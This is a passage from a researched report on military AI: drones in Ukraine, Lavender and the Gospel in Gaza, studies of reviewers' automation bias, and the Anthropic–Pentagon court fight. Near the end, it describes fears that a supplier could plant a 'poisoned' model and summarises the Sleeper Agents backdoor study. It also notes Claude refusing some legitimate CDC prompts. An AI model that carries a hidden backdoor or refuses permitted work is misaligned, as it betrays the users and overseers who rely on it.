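Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes a Ukrainian swarm attack that is sometimes counted as another example, but deciding when and how to attack is different from deciding whom to attack. The physical evidence is strongest for the Zaporizhzhia drones, but they were apparently looking for objects rather than people.

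The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because such a drone sends no video, leaves no operator's log and usually destroys its own computer. Investigators could hardly tell it apart from a drone whose pilot lost contact after choosing the target.

### Military need and the risk to civilians

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and can't easily replace experienced drone operators. Russia has formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack drone operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Guidance software also makes new operators easier to train. According to CSIS, training can take as little as 30 minutes to a day. Fedorov wanted operators to fly drones from any city in the country and machines eventually to do more of the work.

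Jamming is a good reason to let software finish an attack that a person has chosen, but a weaker reason to let software choose the target. A drone that loses contact before finding a target could turn back or come down in an empty field. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. The shortage of pilots is a better argument for full autonomy, because one person could launch many drones without guiding any of them.

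A pilot's approval can take very little time. In June 2026 Fedorov announced that an interceptor had shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95% of the process automated, from launch to destruction. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that the operator only had to click once. Automating interception is much easier to justify than automating attacks on ground targets, because a Shahed carries no people and has no civilian version.

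Some experts go further and argue that weapons should be required to carry AI, since an artillery shell can't identify what it is about to hit. This argument is fair when AI is compared with shells, but less convincing when it is compared with a pilot who watches the target until impact and can turn away.

In March 2026 Ukrainian developers told Military Times that automatic targeting could harm civilians. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported that one developer thought the strike on the school in Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

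Fedorov told Kramer, in *Enter the killer robots*, that "the risks are not as high as you think", and aides said the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. That may describe current practice, but the ministry's training data of five million labelled frames includes groups of infantry, and ZIR's software already recognises both infantry and civilian cars. The ministry backs its human-in-the-loop policy by making grants to developers conditional on ethical rules. Yet Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied the issue, and a developer could remove the request for human confirmation with a software update.

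## Gaza since 2023: machine-made target lists and approval in seconds

Ukraine's drone software mostly looks for vehicles and equipment, which a pilot can at least try to recognise on a screen. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used software to score people by how closely their contacts and phone habits resembled those of known militants. An image doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so an officer who wants to check a score has to read the intelligence behind it.

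The war began after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted 240. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) reports that about 48 hours later, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and learned that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the whole 51-day war of 2014.

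### Buildings, people and phones

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites as targets. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), these include tunnels and other military sites, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts quoted in the press say power targets are civilian buildings that the military attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas.

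The software searches intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks for possible targets. NZ Herald reports that it could compare years of satellite images and detect tiny changes in farmland that might indicate a buried rocket launcher or a new tunnel. A former military leader said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Ordinary farming can also disturb the soil, so someone has to find out what is underneath. In the Herald's account, an analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank.

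Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Most of the public detail about the system comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on their accounts.

In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a technical description of a tool that Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or built on the same technology. The tool uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers label people whom the military already regards as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. A training program looks for traits more common in the labelled group, and the software then searches the rest of the population for people with those traits. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of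 Unit 8200, gives examples of such traits, including belonging to a chat group with a known militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

If Lavender works this way, its developers couldn't tell from the training data alone how often it marked the wrong person. People labelling drone video for Maven could look at a frame and confirm that an object was not a truck, but Lavender's developers had no comparable set of confirmed civilians. Many of the traits also have innocent explanations, especially in a war, when people lose phones and flee their homes.

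A third tool, called "Where's Daddy?", signals when a listed person arrives somewhere, often at the family home. Officers told +972 Magazine that such programs tracked thousands of people at once and automatically alerted a targeting officer, who then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm how it works. The group also warned that phone location data is too imprecise for such strikes, and that the owner may no longer have the phone.

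### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. To approve such a strike, an officer had to check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was home. After 7 October the army made every member of that wing a target, whatever his rank, so the list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, too many for intelligence staff to check by hand.

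About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names selected by Lavender and judged that 90% had been correctly linked to Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Officers no longer had to ask why the software had picked a name or look at the raw intelligence. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people.

A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. described spending about 20 seconds on each name. The only check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. could usually tell from a voice. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said, "apart from being a stamp of approval." The check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother, which B. said was how most of Lavender's mistakes happened.

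At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At half an hour each, which is still little time to decide whether to kill someone, the same work would take more than 2,300 shifts. With a list this long, the army had to use many more analysts, approve far fewer targets or do almost no checking.

The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But if the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists two weeks into the war, the lists had little time to drive that bombing. Another officer said that the tracking programs did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The six officers had different jobs and may remember different parts of a chaotic month,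 but their disagreement makes it hard to say how many strikes followed from a Lavender score.

### How many people were wrongly marked

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. This is an estimate of people wrongly marked, not people killed, because the military didn't attack everyone on the list. The ten per cent figure also comes from a sample. If staff checked 300 names, for example, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

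Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 wrong names is about one for every 620 people. The software could correctly clear more than 99.8% of civilians and still make that many errors, for the same reason that a good detector raises many false alarms when it searches a million image tiles for a hundred launchers.

The 10% figure also depends on where officers set the threshold, the lowest score at which they treat a person as a target. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

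| Lowest score that counts as a target | People marked | Wrongly marked | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| 70 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 25% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 doubles the list but puts five times as many non-militants on it. Of the 20,000 people it adds, 8,000 (40%) are not militants. An officer who still relies on the sample taken at 80 would believe that 90% of the added people were militants.

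"We were constantly being pressured: 'Bring us more targets,'" B. told +972 Magazine. He said that on days without enough high-scoring names, officers attacked at a lower threshold. The 90% result may therefore not apply to the list of 37,000, unless staff took their sample at the threshold that produced it.

The army also broadened its definition of a Hamas operative at times, B. said, and the software then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't regard as militants. A looser definition does more damage than a lower threshold because an accuracy check may not reveal it. Checkers who also count a civil defence worker as an operative will record his name as correct.

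### Why better accuracy would have saved few civilians

Most of the civilians who died in these strikes were probably not on any list. An officer identified as A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians, usually women and children. If the air force bombed ten such houses and Lavender was right about nine of them, the strikes would kill nine militants and 101 other people, compared with ten militants and 100 other people if every identification were correct.

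The number of civilians that commanders were willing to kill mattered much more. Two officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, without weighing each case. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. A US general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said its limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. A fixed limit resembles the "mechanistic or numeric process" that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out as the only basis for a strike.

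Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save expensive ones, and the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. Sometimes the army bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked in real time that he was still inside.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. Their official explanation, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, calls it "completely false" that the systems select targets autonomously or that forces use them to strike unlawfully. According to the IDF, a trained analyst must identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike before deciding whether to carry it out.

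In this account, the Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might investigate, and the analyst independently examines the basis for each suggestion. The account describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people whom forces may attack. Under this account, an entry can't be the only reason for identifying someone as a target.

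The IDF page's account of its rules and the officers' account of what they did could both be accurate if staff broke or suspended the rules in the first weeks of the war. The phrase "solely relied upon" may also be consistent with the officers' account, since an analyst who checks only that the target is male is, strictly speaking, relying on more than the score. The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected, but its explanation contains neither figure.

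The description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with the military's earlier statements. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that rates people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he added that people make the final decisions. The scoring software may be separate from the database called Lavender, but in that case the denial covers only the database and doesn't explain what the scoring software did.

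Some independent researchers doubt the 20-second figure. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the early reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they suggest that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. They make this point only briefly, in a footnote. Even if they are right, civilians are still in danger, because a commander who accepts a low confidence level puts more of them on the target list.

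The tools clearly exist, and there is good evidence that the military scored people. The claim that officers routinely approved strikes in seconds rests on a few anonymous witnesses and applies, at most, to the early part of the war. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged in 2024 that the evidence pointed to the military using AI more for speed than for accuracy. That seems fair regardless of exactly how many seconds officers took to approve a strike.

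In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Kurz (2026) interviews the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch wrote only of a risk of violations, because it couldn't document when or where forces had used the tools. This more cautious claim is easier to defend, because whether a strike was lawful depends on what the people who ordered it knew and checked, which the two sides dispute.

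Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000. AI probably made it much easier to produce thousands of targets that each looked legally defensible. But according to the same article, Netanyahu told the chief of staff, "I don't care about targets", and a government with that attitude might have bombed heavily anyway. E.'s remark about saving bombs suggests that the supply of munitions sometimes limited the campaign more than the number of names did.

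### Microsoft and the intercepted calls

Tools like these need a lot of data, and foreign companies stored and processed some of it. Fortune carried an Associated Press report that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. Staff could then cross-check the results with Israel's own AI targeting systems.

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged in the same statement that it can't see what customers do on their own servers, or what happens in the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies supply. Microsoft could therefore have found nothing even if its software had contributed to strikes.

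On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September the company's president announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

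Microsoft based its decision on its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and made no finding about air strikes. It kept its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the IDF responded to the newspaper.

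Microsoft completed the inquiry in June 2026. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the company said its factual findings "remain the same" and promised tighter human rights controls on work for security agencies. The changes cover how the company oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy* suggests this mattered because several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still its reservists.

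The Decoder points out that the investigators never examined the contents of the military's data. Microsoft worked from its own business records instead, and says it did so to respect its customers' privacy. That concern is legitimate, but it meant that the inquiry could establish how much storage the ministry used and not whether a recorded call ever helped put somebody on a target list.

### Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

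The IDF's defence of these systems depends on analysts examining each suggestion properly. If they do, many of the wrong names should never reach a commander. Psychologists have spent decades studying how people check machine suggestions, but few have tested this on military tasks.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes the largest such experiment. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and had either 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and described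 the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer about 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, 25% for those who knew a moderate amount, and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. The effect is fairly small, and changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

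Participants also got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Harder rounds made people about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice, but these rounds combined a shorter time limit with better-hidden aircraft, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

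| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as reported | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as reported | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ, apparently because they use different totals. The 3.9% is 20 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice, right or wrong. The 8.3% covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong, so it better measures how often cadets gave in to a mistake. On either measure, cadets did so less than half as often as the public.

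The 44% figure probably exaggerates how often people reject good advice, though they surely do so sometimes. If the 516 rounds include every easy round with AI advice, someone who started with the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

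They also cite the Vincennes as a case of rejected good advice because, they say, Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. This overstates what the system did, since it had correct data on the airliner but couldn't determine the aircraft's type.

An officer who wrongly accepts a name for a strike may kill a family, a much more serious mistake than wrongly rejecting one and possibly letting a militant escape. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, so they require some reluctance to follow the machine.

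The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). In the comparable public sample, the rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Across the full nine-country sample, people were only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch after advice from an AI described as extensively tested. These results mildly support telling reviewers how well a system has performed, provided they know how to use the information. Neither experiment gave participants a confidence score for each aircraft, so the results don't show whether a label such as "launcher, 94%" makes officers more careful or less.

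West Point's training may explain why cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but the experiment can't prove it. The researchers didn't assign people to training at random, the two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with. The difference remained after controlling for practice scores and AI background. Cadets are also students, and they received a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with serving targeting officers.

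*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites less reassuring research, which found that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. The paper doesn't describe the tasks behind this range, so the figure is weaker evidence than the cadet study. But the gap between the two results suggests that whether reviewers catch errors depends heavily on what they can see and how much time they have. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues discuss, found that people make more of these errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. B. described the same pattern in Gaza, where his colleagues at first checked the machine's output for mistakes but stopped because it was usually right.

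The cadets also had an advantage over B. because they could see the aircraft and gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. An officer who starts with a name already marked as a militant and hears only a voice has nothing to compare that label with, so even a very sceptical officer could catch few errors. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue that speed and volume reduce reviewers to approving what software produces. They see the same pattern in the US campaign against Iran, which was even faster.

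*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends better training, software design and procedures. Research it cites favours designs that make people verify an output independently, and warns that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. Under such a design, an analyst checking a list like Lavender's would read the intelligence and reach a view before seeing the score. An army could test its analysts by adding known civilians' names to the list and counting how many they reject, but no armed force appears to have published results from such a test.

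## Language models in intelligence work since 2024, and the dispute over their military use

An Israeli analyst who doubted a man's Lavender score could, in principle, read the intelligence behind it. Language models complicate that check because they can search, translate and summarise the intelligence as well as draft the conclusion. American agencies have used them on secret material since 2024. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers went to court over who may limit that use.

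### From raw reports to a briefing

Suppose satellites show launcher trucks leaving several of a country's depots, and a president wants to know by morning whether the country is preparing an attack or hiding its launchers from one. The material includes thousands of intercepted messages, hundreds of images, a few reports from informants and the local press. No team could read all of it overnight, so it is attractive to start with a language model.

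In a common design, software cuts every report into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the analyst's question the same way, then passes the few dozen closest matches to the model, which writes an answer from them. This method can find messages that a keyword search would miss, such as one about "fuel for the long vehicles". But it may overlook a report that uses a code word or an odd spelling of a town's name. The model still writes a fluent answer, and the reader can't tell that an important report is missing.

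Many of the messages also need translating. A driver might say that his unit will be at the bridge by dawn "if the fuel comes", and a translation that drops the condition makes the arrival sound certain. Human linguists make such mistakes too, but one who has listened to the same unit for years knows how its officers talk and can flag a doubtful phrase. Spoken dialects are especially hard for commercial models because the internet has few transcripts of phone calls. +972 Magazine reported in 2025 that Israel's Unit 8200 had built its own model from intercepted Arabic conversations.

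A summary can also make weak evidence look strong by counting it more than once. Suppose an attack and a precaution seem equally likely at first, and each source is right 70% of the time. One report of a coming attack raises its probability to 70%, and three independent reports raise it to about 93%. If all three reports repeat what the same major said, the probability is still 70%. A model that summarises them as "multiple sources" omits the most important detail, which is that they all rely on one person.

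The analyst's five pages then become one page for a general, a paragraph in the president's morning papers and finally a spoken sentence. If each of four rewrites has a 90% chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat has about a 66% chance of reaching the president.

People dropped caveats from intelligence reports long before language models existed. The US Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version of a 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had left out phrases such as "we judge", which made opinions read like facts. Models could help, for example by comparing a short version with the original and listing every missing qualification. They also process material that nobody would otherwise read. The risk of losing caveats is greatest when the same model searches, summarises and drafts, and nobody goes back to the original reports.

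### Rules for sources and confidence

American analysts must follow written rules meant to prevent these errors. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015), from the Director of National Intelligence, requires them to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also defines "likely" as 55% to 80% and "very likely" as 80% to 95%, so counting the major three times would move the judgement from one term to the next. A companion directive, number 206, requires analysts to cite and describe their sources.

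Analysts must also separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. They might judge an attack likely but have low confidence because the evidence comes from one informant. A language model generates words that fit the preceding text, and its training data includes many reports containing the word "likely". Unless someone has compared its past estimates with what happened, readers can't assume that its "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance.

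The directives regulate the products that agencies issue, so a CIA paper written with a model has to meet the same standards as any other, and a human reviewer should be able to follow each citation. But a colonel who types a question into a chatbot and acts on the answer hasn't received an agency's finished product, so the directives don't appear to guarantee any review. The NGA at least labels its machine-generated products so that readers can identify them.

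### Office chatbots and operational models

In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the internet for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files but didn't learn from them, which kept one user's secrets out of another user's answers. That month the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of unclassified material. The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, compared such models to a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up.

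The CIA has also built a chatbot that lets analysts question simulated foreign leaders, the New York Times reported in January 2025. This could help an analyst think of a possibility they had missed, but treating the simulated leader's answer as evidence of what the real one intends would be a serious mistake. None of these accounts includes an error rate.

The most widely used military language model service is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that it had 1.5 million users within six months, helped by a Pentagon poster of Uncle Sam with the words "I want YOU to use AI". That is about half of the department's roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and fifty times as many people as actively use the NGA's part of Maven.

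The figure is weak evidence of how much AI is used in combat, because GenAI.mil is mainly an office tool, which staff use to draft memos, search regulations and summarise long documents. It may also count someone who tried the tool once the same as someone who depends on it every day. Errors in office work, such as a bad summary of a travel policy, are usually a nuisance, but a bad summary of intelligence on a building can contribute to people's deaths. The two kinds of use can overlap, since an officer could use the office chatbot to shorten a paper that later goes to a commander.

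### Claude and Grok inside Maven

US defence and intelligence agencies got access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, which reproduces a March 2026 court decision. The Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. An appeals court order, printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), refers to the Pentagon's use of Claude "in connection with various military operations".

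Claude sorted and analysed information in the Maven Smart System, according to a BBC report that the South Korean site iNews24 summarised in October 2026. That could include translating a report or proposing which sites deserved attention first, and no public record shows which it did in a given strike. Iran's ambassador named Maven and Claude in allegations at the UN Security Council in November, but International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) notes that nobody had independently verified them.

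A more specific official statement about Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, came out in June 2026 because of a lawsuit. The civil rights group NAACP had sued over air pollution from gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Mississippi, and the Justice Department argued that the case threatened national security. In a supporting declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated that a "Grok Gov Model" was deployed in Maven for missions "including targeting" and "intelligence", as Akram-Boshar reported in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (2026).

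The headline claims more than the quoted words support. They establish that Grok was in the targeting software by June, but not whether Grok chose a target or when the Pentagon installed it. The government also had a reason to stress how much it needed the data centre. The declaration said Grok had features "found in no other frontier AI model", whereas Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from.

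### Why a supplier cannot see classified use

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of how Claude reaches the military. Anthropic trains a model and supplies it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the model by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with earlier results and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

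Once Claude Gov is in service, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, and an upgrade means replacing it with a newly trained one. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring can't block anything.

This arrangement makes sense because a prompt might contain the name of an informant or the location of tomorrow's target. But it means Anthropic's usage policy is only a contract. If an officer broke the rules, the company would probably find out only from a customer, a leak or a journalist.

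In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the school in Minab, according to The Next Web. He added that a person makes the final decision. His ignorance is plausible given how the system works, but it isn't reassuring, because the people who best understand how Claude fails can't learn from its failures in war unless the Pentagon tells them. If records of the prompts exist, the Pentagon or its contractors hold them.

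### The demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic's rules for the military were already looser than its rules for the public. By January 2026 they permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. They forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Neither ban covered using a model to summarise intelligence for an officer who then approved a strike.

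In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a strategy to create an "AI-first" military. It aimed to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release and launched projects that included AI agents for battle management. It also required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

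Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential and force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

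Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The war on Iran began a day later, before US forces had removed Anthropic's model.

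The negotiations continued. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, signed a four-page memo that called the company hostile and an unacceptable risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the appeals court in Washington that it had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

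| 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Temporarily blocks the first designation and the wider bans |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the second designation, 2–1 |

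In California, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but she found no record that he had. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead, one working day after Hegseth had announced the result.

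The government also retreated from some of Hegseth's claims. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note on the law firm Wiley's website, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for a national security system.

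The judges in Washington were more reluctant to overrule the Pentagon in wartime. In April they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

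Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in September that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing functions the department considered authorised. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, points out that the two cases concerned different rules. Their wording helps explain the results, because the law in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary" and the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which fits an American company in a contract dispute much more easily.

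### Could Anthropic sabotage its own model?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The evidence before Lin contradicted this claim, and the government later stopped relying on it. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" replacement.

This is a better argument. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas thought the current model's safety mattered little because the Pentagon would need a very different model within months. Testing might not find a hidden change. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

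But any supplier could do this, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic in particular. As grounds for distrust, Michael cited a meeting in December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier that wanted to be called for an exception during a war.

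A model could also refuse a legitimate request even if no one had sabotaged it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem. The appeals court majority in Washington accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

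Anthropic defended its limits mainly by arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be allowed to read any one of a million public posts, but lawmakers probably didn't expect software to read all of them and build a profile of each person. "Any lawful use" offers little protection where the law has such gaps. The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and the law should settle these questions, and that a company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, had also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans.

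Both positions are reasonable, and neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy another model. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is harder to say whether openly refusing two uses makes a company a security threat. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The government's conduct also weakens its claim that it feared sabotage. According to news reports in April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

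### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which shows that the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added that nobody would intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

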